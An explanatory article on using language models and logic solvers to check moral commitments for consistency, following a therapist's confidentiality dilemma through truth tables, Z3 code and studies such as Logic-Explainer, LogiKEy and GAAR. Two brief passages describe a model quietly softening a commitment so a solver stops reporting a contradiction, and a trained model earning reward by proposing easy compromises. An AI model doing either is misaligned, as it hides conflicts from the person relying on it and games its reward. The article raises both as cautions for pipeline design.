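# Translating moral commitments into formal logic to check their consistency

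## Moral commitments, consistency and what a solver does

Most people accept general moral principles and also hold firm judgements about particular cases. They express both in ordinary language, where it is easy to accept several sentences that cannot all be true. To check for this, someone can write each sentence as a logical formula and run a program called a solver, which works out whether the formulas can all be true together, or whether one follows from the others. Philosophers and logicians have long written such formulas by hand. Large language models can now draft them from plain text, which makes the check practical for long lists of sentences and for people with no training in logic.

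Here, a *commitment* is a moral principle or a judgement about a case that someone accepts and can revise. A *formalization* is a formula that someone offers as a translation of a sentence, together with a key that gives the meaning of its symbols. The *target logic* is the formal system the formula belongs to.

One example runs through the whole text. A patient tells a therapist, in confidence, that he intends to attack a woman he knows. The therapist accepts four commitments:

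- C1: A therapist ought to keep a patient's confidences.
- C2: One ought to warn a person in serious danger.
- C3: One ought to obey the law.
- C4: One ought not to lie.

The therapist also believes two things about the situation:

- B1: Warning this person requires disclosing what the patient said.
- B2: The law here requires the same disclosure.

No sentence on the list directly denies another, so the conflict is easy to overlook. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, call a set of commitments minimally consistent when it never contains both a sentence and its negation, but note that such a set can still contain a less obvious contradiction. They illustrate this with trolley cases, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless someone sacrifices a single person. Suppose someone believes that the sacrifice is impermissible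 in some of these cases, that one can never save both the single person and the group, and that saving the largest possible number of lives is always obligatory. These three views cannot all be true, but recognizing this requires an inference.

### Consistency in moral reasoning

If commitments contradict each other, at least one must be dropped or revised, and logic alone does not determine which. The standard account of how to proceed is *reflective equilibrium*, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for rules of inference in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a 1955 book chapter. On his account, people drop a rule when it allows an inference they refuse to accept, and drop an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to give up. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) credited Goodman, applied the idea to moral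 philosophy and named it. One starts from judgements made under good conditions, looks for principles that fit them, and revises whichever side seems weaker until the two agree. Rawls treats even the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust as only provisionally fixed.

This picture relies heavily on two logical notions, consistency and entailment. Entailment matters because the principles are supposed to yield the judgements, not just be compatible with them. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020), a study of legal argument, describes the end-point of the process in the same way. Beisbart and colleagues make both notions exact in a computer model. A simulated agent has a set of commitments and a theory, and the model scores the pair on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how simple the theory is, and how faithful the commitments remain to the ones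 the agent started with. To count as a reflective equilibrium, the pair must have a top score, and the theory and commitments must be consistent with each other. To count as a *full* reflective equilibrium, the theory must also entail every commitment and nothing else.

Their model is built on the assumption that we already know which sentences follow from which. For a list of moral views in English, nobody has that information in advance. One way to get it is to translate the views into formal logic and run a solver on them.

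Consistency is a modest requirement. Someone who sincerely judges that killing at random is morally required could hold a perfectly consistent set of commitments. Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be little more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted in Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*). Defenders of the method reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, that the justification comes from the process, in which a person considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Most of them also don't exclude inconsistent judgements from the start, because they think people should decide what counts as consistent during the process, in light of all the relevant theory. A solver, however, needs a definition of consistency before it can begin.

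### Formulas, models and entailment

Propositional logic is the simplest target logic in common use. Its *formulas* consist of letters that stand for whole sentences, joined by connectives: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". An *assignment* makes each letter true or false, and this determines whether every longer formula is true or false. The formula ¬d is true exactly when d is false. The formula w → d is false when w is true and d is false, and true otherwise.

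A *model* of a set of formulas is an assignment that makes every formula in the set true. The set is *consistent* if it has at least one model. Textbooks call such a set "jointly satisfiable", as in the Open Logic Project's *Semantic concepts*. Solvers print "satisfiable" for a consistent set and "unsatisfiable" for an inconsistent one.

Let d stand for "the therapist discloses what the patient said" and w for "the therapist warns the woman". Each can be true or false, so there are four possible assignments, and a truth table lists them all.

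| d | w | ¬d | w | w → d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | false | true |

Any two of the three formulas on the right are both true in some row. For example, if the therapist warns without disclosing, ¬d and w are true and w → d is false. No row makes all three true, so the set {¬d, w, w → d} is inconsistent even though every pair in it is consistent. A person who compared the commitments two at a time would miss the inconsistency.

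A set of formulas *entails* a further formula if that formula is true in every model of the set, which is also the definition in a University of Rochester text on logic. In the table, w and w → d are both true only in the top row, where d is also true, so together they entail d. A set entails a formula exactly when adding that formula's negation makes the set inconsistent. To test whether w and w → d entail d, one can therefore add ¬d and check whether the three formulas have a model. They do not, so the entailment holds.

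Under this definition, an inconsistent set entails every formula, because it has no models in which a formula could be false. If a person's formalized commitments contain a contradiction anywhere, a solver will report that they imply both that the therapist ought to disclose and that the therapist ought not to, along with any unrelated claim. The consistency check therefore has to come before any attempt to draw consequences.

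### What the programs return

A truth table for four letters needs 16 rows, and one for thirty letters needs more than a billion, so programs use more efficient search methods. These programs fall into a few families that differ in what they output.

A *SAT solver* takes propositional formulas and either returns an assignment that makes them all true or reports that none exists. An *SMT* (satisfiability modulo theories) *solver*, such as Microsoft Research's Z3, does the same for formulas that can also involve numbers and other structured objects, though it may return "unknown". A *theorem prover* returns a proof that a conclusion follows from some premises, if it finds one. A *model finder* returns a model of the formulas, which for an invalid argument is a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

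It helps to run a prover and a model finder side by side. Propositional logic is simple enough that a SAT solver always reaches an answer, given enough time. For first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no program can settle every case. If a prover reaches its time limit without a proof, the question remains open, but a model finder may still settle it by finding a counterexample. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, use both kinds of program to test formalizations of philosophical arguments. They require that the premises be consistent as well as that the conclusion follow, since contradictory premises entail any conclusion. Even for the simplest arguments, they expect to assess candidate formalizations several hundred times, too often to write out the proofs by hand.

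### The therapist's commitments as formulas

The simplest translation of the example keeps d and w and adds l for "the therapist obeys the law" and x for "the therapist lies". "Ought p" becomes plain p. The last column of the table gives each formula's literal meaning under this key.

| Sentence | Formula | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | ¬d | The therapist does not disclose what the patient said. |
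| C2 | w | The therapist warns the woman. |
| C3 | l | The therapist obeys the law. |
| C4 | ¬x | The therapist does not lie. |
| B1 | w → d | If the therapist warns her, the therapist discloses. |
| B2 | l → d | If the therapist obeys the law, the therapist discloses. |

No assignment makes all six formulas true, so they are inconsistent. An assignment that did would have to make w true, because of C2, and then d true, because of B1. But C1 is ¬d, so d would also have to be false, and no assignment gives a letter both values.

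A SAT solver finds the contradiction in nearly the same steps. It first rewrites w → d as the equivalent ¬w ∨ d, "either no warning or a disclosure". Since w is itself one of the formulas, it must be true. That makes ¬w false, so the solver has to set d to true to satisfy ¬w ∨ d, which contradicts ¬d. Here each step forces the next. In larger problems the forced steps run out, and the solver has to guess a value, follow the consequences, and back up when it hits a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the reason for each contradiction so that they don't repeat it.

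The law leads to the same contradiction, because C3 and B2 also force d to be true. A therapist who gave up the duty to warn would therefore still face it. Dropping C1 would remove the contradiction, but there is no logical reason to prefer that repair, and finding the smallest conflicting groups of formulas is a separate task. C4 plays no part in the contradiction because its letter x occurs in no other formula, and setting x to false satisfies it whatever the therapist does about the patient's secret. A reader may feel that honesty bears on the case, for example if the woman asks the therapist directly whether she is in danger, but that would need a further premise connecting silence with lying, which the list doesn't contain.

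Without B1 and B2, the remaining formulas ¬d, w, l and ¬x are consistent. They have a model in which w and l are true and d and x are false. It describes a therapist who warns the woman, keeps the secret and obeys the law, which the facts make impossible. The contradiction depends on the *bridge premises*, the factual statements that connect the commitments. In a paper that Brun and colleagues summarize, Manuel Cordes argues that reflective equilibrium generally depends on factual beliefs in this way, because a principle matches a judgement about a case only when the judgement follows from the principle plus beliefs about the facts. When those beliefs change, the principle may have to change too. Cordes's example is the rule in British law against reopening a decided case, which came to clash with people's convictions once DNA testing was available.

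### What the translation leaves out

The table's last column contains no "ought". C1 concerns what a therapist should do, but ¬d is a statement about what this therapist does. Logicians who want to keep the difference add an operator O, so that O ¬d means "it ought to be that the therapist does not disclose". Leaving O out is a choice, and the verdict depends on it. Even this short translation illustrates Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's slogan that "every formalization is an interpretation".

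Without O, the six formulas describe a therapist who fulfils every duty on the list, and the solver's result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such therapist is possible under B1 and B2. This is a real finding about the situation, but it does not by itself show that the commitments contradict each other. Someone might hold that the therapist ought to keep the secret and also ought to warn the woman, and that the case is tragic because every course of action breaks a duty. With O included, whether O ¬d, O w and w → d can all be true depends on the target logic's rules for O, which differ among deontic logics (logics of obligation).

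The plain translation also cannot represent a broken duty. If the therapist has already told the woman everything and someone adds this fact to the list as d, the solver will report a contradiction between ¬d and d, even with C2, C3 and both bridge premises removed. But it is possible that the therapist ought to have kept the secret and did not.

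## How a pipeline turns text into a verdict

The formulas in the previous section were already written, but in practice a pipeline, or chain of programs, has to produce them from a paragraph of ordinary prose, then run a solver and explain the result. The general design dates from 2023, when Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM each had a language model translate a reasoning problem into formal statements and left the inference to a solver. Later systems such as Logic-LM++ (2024) keep this division of labour and mainly try to improve the translation.

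Suppose the therapist writes: "I owe my patients confidentiality, and I have to warn anyone who is in serious danger. But I can't warn her without telling her what he said." These two sentences contain C1, C2 and B1. The table shows how a typical pipeline processes them.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Can a program check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text | The therapist's paragraph | C1, C2 and B1 as separate statements | No |
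| Fixing a key | The three statements | d and w, each with its meaning | Only that every symbol has an entry |
| Writing formulas | The statements and the key | ¬d, w, w → d | No |
| Repairing syntax | The formulas as computer code | Code that the solver can read | Yes |
| Checking the premises | All the premises together | "Unsatisfiable" | Yes |
| Calling the solver on a question | Consistent premises and a possible conclusion | Whether the conclusion follows | Yes |
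| Returning feedback | An error message, a model or a failed proof | Revised statements or formulas | Only by running the checks again |
| Reporting | The verdict and the key | An explanation in English | No |

### The stages on the therapist's text

A language model splits the text. It must also mark C1 and C2 as commitments and B1 as a factual claim, because the therapist can give up a commitment but cannot change a fact. If the model treats the second sentence as a complaint and leaves it out, only ¬d and w remain, and they are consistent. Many texts never state a premise like B1. Supplying missing premises is part of reconstructing an argument, which the next section covers.

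The key matters because a solver doesn't use the meanings of the symbols. Suppose the language model formalizes each sentence separately, introducing k, "the therapist keeps the confidence", for C1 and writing w → d for B1. The set {k, w, w → d} is satisfied when all three letters are true, so the solver finds no conflict. It would need the further formula k → ¬d to connect keeping the confidence with not disclosing. If the language model fixes one key for the whole text first, it has to use d in C1, and no connecting formula is needed. A program can confirm that every symbol has an entry in the key, but not whether two entries describe the same thing in different words.

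The model then writes the formulas in the solver's input language. For Z3, the SMT solver from the previous section, the three statements look like this:

```
(declare-const d Bool)
(declare-const w Bool)
(assert (not d))
(assert w)
(assert (=> w d))
(check-sat)
```

The first two lines introduce the letters, each "assert" adds a formula, and the last line checks whether the formulas can all be true. Z3 puts the connective first, so `(=> w d)` is w → d. Z3 returns "unsat".

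Language models sometimes drop a bracket or use a letter they have not declared. Z3 then returns an error message, which the pipeline passes to the model with a request for a corrected version. This catches only errors of form, not mistranslations. If the model had written `(=> d w)`, "if the therapist discloses, the therapist warns her", Z3 would accept the file and return "sat", because the three formulas can then all be true if the therapist warns her without disclosing.

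For this text, the premise check already gives the main result, which is that the three formulas are inconsistent. An inconsistent set entails everything, so the pipeline should not test what follows from all three. It can still test what follows from a consistent subset, such as C2 and B1, by adding the negation of the possible conclusion.

People used this method on hand-written codes of ethics before language models could draft the formulas. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) considered two hospital robots, one able to end a patient's life support and the other able to delay pain medication. They wrote four possible codes for the robots in standard deontic logic, along with rules that rank the outcomes. To test whether a code guarantees the best outcome, they added the formula "it is permitted that the best outcome does not occur" and checked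 the whole set for a contradiction. Only the code that forbids both acts produced one, so only that code guarantees the best outcome. The theorem prover took about 2.6 seconds.

They had to state each ranking rule twice, once for the actual situation and once for all ideal situations, those in which all duties are fulfilled. B1 must also be stated both ways if the commitments contain an O. In standard deontic logic, O ¬d, O w and w → d are consistent, because w → d describes only the actual situation. Replacing w → d with O(w → d) makes the set inconsistent. The language model has to get this right when it writes the formulas, because the solver will accept either version.

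When a pipeline checks commitments, its feedback to the model should treat syntax errors and contradictions differently. A syntax error is a mistake in the formalization, and the model should fix it. A contradiction may also be a mistake, or it may be the result the therapist wants to know about. If the pipeline sends "unsat" back as one more error, the model can remove the contradiction by softening C2 to "warn her unless that breaks a confidence". The formulas are then consistent, but the therapist never hears about the conflict. The pipeline should therefore report a contradiction to the person, or at least not let the model change a commitment without telling them.

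The verdict is translated back into English for the final report, and no program can guarantee that the translation is accurate. A language model could easily write that the therapist's principles contradict each other, even though formulas without an O cannot show that. Printing each formula's literal meaning next to the original sentence lets the therapist notice the mistake.

### Using failed proofs to improve an explanation

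*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Logic-Explainer, a system built around the feedback stage. Given a short statement about a wrong act, such as "I crushed the frog", the system has to name the norm that the act breaks and give an explanation from which the violation follows.

The language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, drafts an explanation and a guess at the broken norm. It then translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language of if-then rules. Under one rule fixed in advance, an act violates the norm of physical care if it is a physical harm and the victim is an animal. In its explanation, the model adds that a frog is an animal, that crushing is a compression, and that a compression is a pushing force.

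The solver uses *backward chaining*. It starts from the conclusion, looks for a rule that implies it, and tries to prove that rule's conditions in the same way. For the frog, it has to prove that the victim is an animal, which the explanation states, and that crushing is a physical harm. No rule has "physical harm" as its conclusion, so an ordinary Prolog program would fail here. Logic-Explainer uses a variant called NLProlog, which accepts a near match between two terms if their measured similarity in meaning is high enough. "Pushing force" scores 0.823 against "physical harm", above the threshold of 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

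This lets the solver handle the many ways a model can phrase the same idea. It also weakens the proof, because no rule states that a pushing force harms anyone. Nudging a dog off a sofa would violate the norm of physical care in the same way if the model described the nudge as a pushing force.

If the solver proves the norm that the model guessed, the process stops. Otherwise the system discards every fact not used in a proof, prompts the model for the missing premises and lets it revise its guess. One test statement was "I left from the prison without checking out". The first explanation described prison as an institution of authority and checking out as a safety procedure, but the solver found no proof because no premise connected leaving with disobedience. The second attempt supplied that premise along with several remarks the proof did not need. The third kept three premises, all of which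 the proof used.

Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easier and 145 harder statements from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral scenarios. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the percentage of explanations that were valid, and the last two give a score out of 100 for naming the norm that the human annotators judged right.

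| | Valid, easier | Valid, harder | Right norm, easier | Right norm, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22.9 | 10.3 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no refinement | 40.4 | 31.7 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, three rounds | 65.1 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Humans | – | – | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Three rounds of refinement raised validity by more than 23 points on both sets, but raised the score for naming the right norm by only 4.8 and 0.3 points. An explanation counts as valid when the solver proves the norm that the model guessed, even if that guess is wrong. Refinement also cut the share of valid explanations with unnecessary premises from 86.6% to 4.6% on the easier statements. Quan and colleagues examined a sample of the explanations that stayed invalid and judged that about 82% lacked a plausible premise and that the rest contained no recognizable argument.

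The same group's Explanation-Refiner (2024) replaced NLProlog with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts no near matches, and showed the model the step where its proof failed. A 2025 follow-up focused on translation, with methods for preserving more of a sentence's meaning and fixing syntax errors.

Logic-Explainer would not help the therapist much. It searches for the single best proof that an act breaks a norm, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reason precisely about dilemmas. To find the conflict between C1 and C2, a system has to represent both commitments together in a logic that gives "ought" a definite meaning.

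### One prover for many logics

There are many deontic logics and few provers for them. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a framework, LogiKEy, that avoids the need to write a new prover for each logic. LogiKEy defines each logic inside *higher-order logic*, a language that can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual things. Good existing provers and model finders for higher-order logic can then work on all the logics defined in it.

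The technique treats a sentence as a property of possible situations, which logicians call worlds. The letter d becomes the property that a world has if the therapist discloses in it. A relation R connects each world s to the worlds that are ideal from the standpoint of s. The operator O then has an explicit definition:

(O p)(s) = for every world t, if R(s, t), then p(t)

In words, p ought to be the case at s if p holds in every world that is ideal from s. If O ¬d, O w and O(w → d) are all true at s, and s has at least one ideal world t, then ¬d, w and w → d must all be true at t, which the truth table in the previous section shows is impossible. Standard deontic logic requires every world to have at least one ideal world, so the three O formulas are inconsistent in it. Without that requirement, they have a model consisting of a world with no ideal worlds, where every O formula is true because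 there is no ideal world in which it could fail. In LogiKEy, switching between these logics means adding or deleting one assumption about R, and the provers stay the same.

This part of the translation can be proved correct. Before relying on a new definition, LogiKEy's users are supposed to prove that it is *faithful*, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues cite such a proof for system E, a logic of conditional obligations. No comparable proof exists for the step from an English sentence to a deontic formula, which LogiKEy leaves to people, ideally a team of logicians, lawyers and ethicists.

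Benzmüller and colleagues tried the approach on rules about personal data. A company must process data lawfully, must erase data that it has processed unlawfully, and must keep data that it has processed lawfully. They added the fact that the company had processed one person's data unlawfully. With the rules in standard deontic logic, the model finder found no model, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. They then asked whether someone ought to kill Mary, who has no part in the case, and the provers proved that too. In system E, the same rules and fact had a model, and the model finder produced a counterexample to the claim about Mary. The contradiction came from the way standard deontic logic handles duties that apply after a violation, which a later section discusses.

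As with first-order logic, a prover may run out of time without an answer. Model finders search only finite models, so in one student's project they were of no use for a logic of action and time that has only infinite models.

The most ambitious test concerns an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. He claimed that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalized the argument in Isabelle/HOL. They needed a logic that combines conditional obligation with possibility and necessity, and a treatment of the word "I", since the argument is made from the agent's own point of view. They used the model finder to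 build a model with one individual and two worlds, which showed that their premises were consistent.

The formal argument runs roughly as follows. I act for some purpose, so I consider that purpose good. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so they are necessarily good for me. Therefore I ought to have them, and it ought to be possible for me to have them. So nobody ought to interfere with them, which is what having a right to them means. The same reasoning holds for any agent, so every agent has this right.

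The proof went through only after Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had added premises that Gewirth's original argument had left unstated or put differently:

- If something is necessarily good for me and it is possible, I ought to pursue it.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not possible for the people concerned.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. Gewirth's argument relies on Kant's simpler principle that "ought" implies "can", which was not enough for the proof.

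Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe these problems as minor. The change to Kant's principle does look minor, since they point to a passage where Gewirth writes something close to their version. The premise about goodness matters more. Gewirth wanted to reach a moral principle from non-moral starting points, and this premise takes the argument from what an agent values to what ought to happen. A critic who rejects it can accept the rest of the proof, which Isabelle checks in under a second, and still reject the conclusion. Formalization made this dependence easier to see, because the prover could not verify the step without a premise.

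### Testing whether a dilemma is genuine

A solver can also filter what a language model extracts from text. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, wanted moral dilemmas for training a small language model to argue well. They needed cases with no easy compromise, because a model could learn to earn its reward by proposing one. They gave passages from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* to a larger model, Gemma-4 31B. For each dilemma it found, this model wrote a formula P for the situation and formulas D₁ and D₂ for the two competing duties. Z3 then ran three checks:

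1. P and D₁ are consistent.
2. P and D₂ are consistent.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ together are inconsistent.

A candidate had to pass all three checks, and 156 of 185 did. The therapist's case would also pass, with w → d as P, ¬d as D₁ and w as D₂. Given B1, the therapist can keep the secret or warn the woman, but not both. If P left out B1, the case would fail the third check, because the formulas would allow the therapist to do both.

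A pass therefore shows that the formulas describe a real conflict between two duties, each of which the person could fulfil on its own. The pipeline relies on the larger model's judgment that P describes what happens in the novel, that the passage involves these duties, and that they exclude each other there. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks only the model's encoding of the story.

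The prompt for the extracting model weakens the third check further. It says the duties should exclude each other where possible, and suggests writing one as a formula X and the other as its negation. Two such formulas contradict each other whatever P is, so a candidate in this form passes as long as P does not settle whether X is true. The therapist's case could pass with "warn her" and "do not warn her" as the duties and no mention of the secret that creates the problem. Passing in this way shows little more than that the model followed the suggestion.

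The sample dilemma in the prompt, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, would fail the test at the second check. The formulas for the situation include "he stole the bread", and the duty to obey the law becomes "he did not steal the bread", so this duty is inconsistent with P. This is the problem of the broken duty from the previous section.

The same mistake turned up in a separate set of dilemmas that a model invented without drawing on any novels. Of the first 130, 101 passed. Twenty failed because the person could fulfil both duties, and in seven of these the model had left the description of the situation empty. Eight failed because one duty was impossible by itself, mostly because the situation already contained a fact that contradicted the duty. One had a syntax error.

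The training changed how the small model argued more than how well it judged. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The "consistency" in the paper's title refers to how stable the verdicts are when the options are reordered, which is separate from the logical consistency that Z3 tested.

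The test also can't show which duty should take priority. Each duty is encoded as an absolute requirement, so the formulas can't express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest giving the duties weights and having a solver look for the option that satisfies the weightiest ones. Someone would still have to choose the weights, and in the therapist's case that choice would settle the dilemma.

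## Reconstructing the argument behind a moral claim

People usually give a verdict and a reason rather than a neat list of principles like C1 to C4. Suppose the therapist says, "I shouldn't tell her what he said. He told me in confidence." The therapist hasn't stated the principle that connects the reason to the verdict, so a pipeline that formalizes only these two sentences has no principle to check. Logicians call an argument with an unstated part an *enthymeme*. *Argument reconstruction* means writing out an argument's premises, stated and unstated, so that the conclusion follows from them.

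### Validity, faithfulness and charity

A reconstruction is *valid* if its premises entail its conclusion. It is *faithful* if it keeps the content and intent of the original without adding or distorting anything. A solver can check validity, but judging faithfulness takes a reader who understands the text. Even in the therapist's two-sentence argument, adding a premise that makes the reconstruction valid can make it unfaithful.

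| Premise added to "He told me in confidence" | Does "I ought not to tell her" follow? | Would the therapist accept the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist ought normally to keep a patient's confidences. | No, because this case may be an exception | Very likely |
| If he told me in confidence, I ought not to tell her. | Yes | Perhaps, until someone mentions the danger she is in |
| A therapist ought never to disclose what a patient says in confidence. | Yes | Probably not, since it forbids disclosure even if the patient later agrees to it |

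The premise the therapist most likely has in mind does not make the argument valid, and the premises that do make it valid go beyond what the therapist said.

The usual guide in such cases is the *principle of charity*. *DeepA2* (Betz and Richardson, 2021) describes it as choosing an interpretation that is as strong and plausible as possible. This protects the speaker from a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to refute. But charity does not settle the choice in the therapist's case, because the strict rule makes the argument stronger, while "normally" makes the premise more plausible.

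Betz and Richardson give two reconstructions of an argument against destroying human embryos, whose only stated reason is that it is wrong to intentionally kill innocent human beings. One adds the premise that a human embryo is an innocent human being. The other adds that if it is wrong to kill innocent human beings, it is wrong to kill a human embryo. Both are valid, and Betz and Richardson count them as equally legitimate, but they can give different results in a consistency check. Suppose the speaker also believes that the state ought to protect every innocent human being, but need do nothing about embryos that die naturally. These beliefs contradict the first reconstruction but not the second, because only the first classifies embryos as innocent human beings.

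A reconstruction can make a moral claim stronger than it was in the source text. One source text presents a dilemma about experiments on animals: if the animal is not like us, there is no reason to perform the experiment, and if it is like us, we ought not to perform it. The reconstruction has "it is wrong to perform the experiment" in both cases, so it follows that the experiment is wrong. But having no reason to do something doesn't make it wrong. The speaker may well think that hurting an animal for no reason is wrong, but the reconstruction adds this further commitment without stating it.

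### From many attempts to a feedback loop

Betz and Richardson built a system around these ideas before today's large language models existed. They trained T5, a 770-million-parameter model, on artificial texts. To make each text, they started with a valid argument and wrote it up as prose, leaving out some premises and inserting irrelevant sentences. The model learned 21 small tasks, such as finding the stated reasons, drafting the argument and formalizing a premise. By chaining these tasks in different orders, they obtained 16 routes from a text to an argument. In one, the model drafts an argument, uses the draft to search the text again for reasons, and rebuilds the argument from what it finds.

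Betz and Richardson tested the routes on similar artificial texts about other subjects. The model formalized its own reconstructions, and a theorem prover checked their validity. A little over 70% of the reconstructions from each of three main routes were valid. When all 16 routes were pooled, virtually every text had at least one valid reconstruction. Such a system can use the prover to select a valid one.

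This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was trained to turn any text into a valid argument, even a text whose argument is plainly fallacious. Its difficulties were slightly more informative, since the original argument tended to be invalid when different routes led to conflicting reconstructions. Classifiers that used signs of this kind predicted whether an argument was valid about 10% better than chance.

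Later systems use a loop. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, wanted to find criticisms in reviews of AI conference papers that rest on false premises. That required listing each criticism's premises, including the unstated ones. Their engine works as follows:

1. A language model copies out the reviewer's conclusion and reasons, then drafts a full set of premises with formulas and a key.
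2. The model writes a program for Z3, which tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they do not, or if the conclusion is itself one of the premises, the engine returns to step 1 with a message about the fault.
3. The model uses the key to translate the formulas back into English.
4. Acting as a judge, the model compares this English version with the original criticism. If it finds the version unfaithful, its reasons go back to step 1.

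The engine runs for at most ten rounds. Because of step 3, the judge assesses what the formulas mean, so it can detect unintended changes made during formalization.

With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, a single attempt gave a valid reconstruction 89.5% of the time, and human annotators rated the reconstructions' faithfulness at 2.91 out of 5. With the loop, every reconstruction was valid and the faithfulness rating rose to 4.47. Arguments took about three rounds on average.

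One of the paper's examples shows why testing validity alone would be inadequate. A reviewer remarked that the researchers could have tried a cheaper method and that the result would be interesting to see. In the single attempt, the model concluded that they *should* have tried it, after adding the premise that if researchers could have done something interesting, they should have done it. The argument was valid, but it contained an obligation the reviewer never asserted. In the loop's version, the conclusion was only that the cheaper method would have been interesting to evaluate.

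### Argument types, fallacies and three tests of faithfulness

The ReviewScore engine treats every argument as deductive and free of fallacies. Moral and political arguments often are not, and on such texts it tended to turn generalizations from examples into strict proofs. A follow-up paper, *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026), presents GAAR, an engine meant for arguments of any kind.

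GAAR gives the model a list of argument types, with a template for each. The short list contains deduction, induction (generalizing from cases), analogy and abduction (inferring the best explanation). A longer list contains 60 everyday patterns, such as argument from expert opinion, from the work of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. An argument can look like a mistake under one type and not another. Suppose the therapist reasons, "If he were serious, he would have bought a weapon. He has bought a weapon. So he is serious." This is a formal fallacy if read as a deduction, because he might have bought the weapon for another reason. As an abduction it is a reasonable guess, and GAAR's template would make it valid by adding the premise that if his seriousness explains the purchase, he is serious.

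Before drafting, GAAR has the model look for fallacies. If it finds a formal one, the engine skips the validity check so that the reconstruction can keep the original's error. GAAR also splits faithfulness into three tests. *Accuracy* requires that the premises and conclusion mean what the author meant, *completeness* requires every premise the argument needs, and *parsimony* excludes premises it doesn't need. Finally, a solver searches for every minimal set of premises that proves the conclusion, and the engine deletes any premise that appears in none of them.

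Ryu and colleagues apply these steps to a short argument for allowing abortion. Its premises are that we allow contraception, that abortion has the same effect because it also prevents a potential human being from developing, and that the morning-after pill is even closer to abortion. Its conclusion is that we should allow abortion.

The model's first draft added two premises that the argument left unstated. In this draft, P(x) means that x prevents the development of a potential human being, M(x) means that x has the morally relevant property, and L(x) means that we allow, or should allow, x. The symbol ∀ means "for every".

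- ∀x (P(x) → M(x))
- ∀x ∀y ((M(x) ∧ M(y) ∧ L(x)) → L(y))

Contraception and abortion both satisfy P, so by the first formula both satisfy M. We allow contraception, so by the second formula L also holds of abortion. The solver confirmed that the argument was valid. It also found that the proof did not use the premise about the morning-after pill, so the engine deleted that premise.

The judge then rejected the draft as inaccurate. The added premises were too general, since they also covered abstinence and celibacy, which the author was not discussing. They would even support allowing forced sterilization, which also prevents potential human beings from developing. The judge also objected that the conclusion was about what we allow, while the author was arguing about what we should allow. This happened because the key gave L both meanings.

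In the second round, the model used separate symbols for "we allow" and "we should allow". It replaced the general rules with the narrower premise that if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. This version passed every test, but it still omitted the morning-after pill, which the author had offered as the closer analogy. A solver can show that a proof works without a premise, but it can't show that the premise was unimportant to the speaker.

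### GAAR's results

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with the older engine and with models given only a prompt for a reconstruction. Both engines ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also did much of the evaluation. To measure validity, it translated each prompted reconstruction into first-order formulas, which a solver then checked. A human expert found almost no errors in a sample of its translations. To measure faithfulness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared GAAR's reconstruction with each of the others and chose the more faithful one. The percentages in the last column exclude ties.

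| Method | Valid (%) | Preferred to GAAR for faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 39.2 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 59.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| ReviewScore engine | 100 | 21.4 |
| GAAR, four argument types | 100 | – |

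The ReviewScore engine had perfect validity but poor faithfulness, which is strong evidence that a reconstruction can be valid without being faithful. The judge preferred its version in only 21.4% of the decided comparisons, a lower share than for any of the prompted models. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won almost half of its decided comparisons with GAAR, so GAAR's clear advantage over it is in validity.

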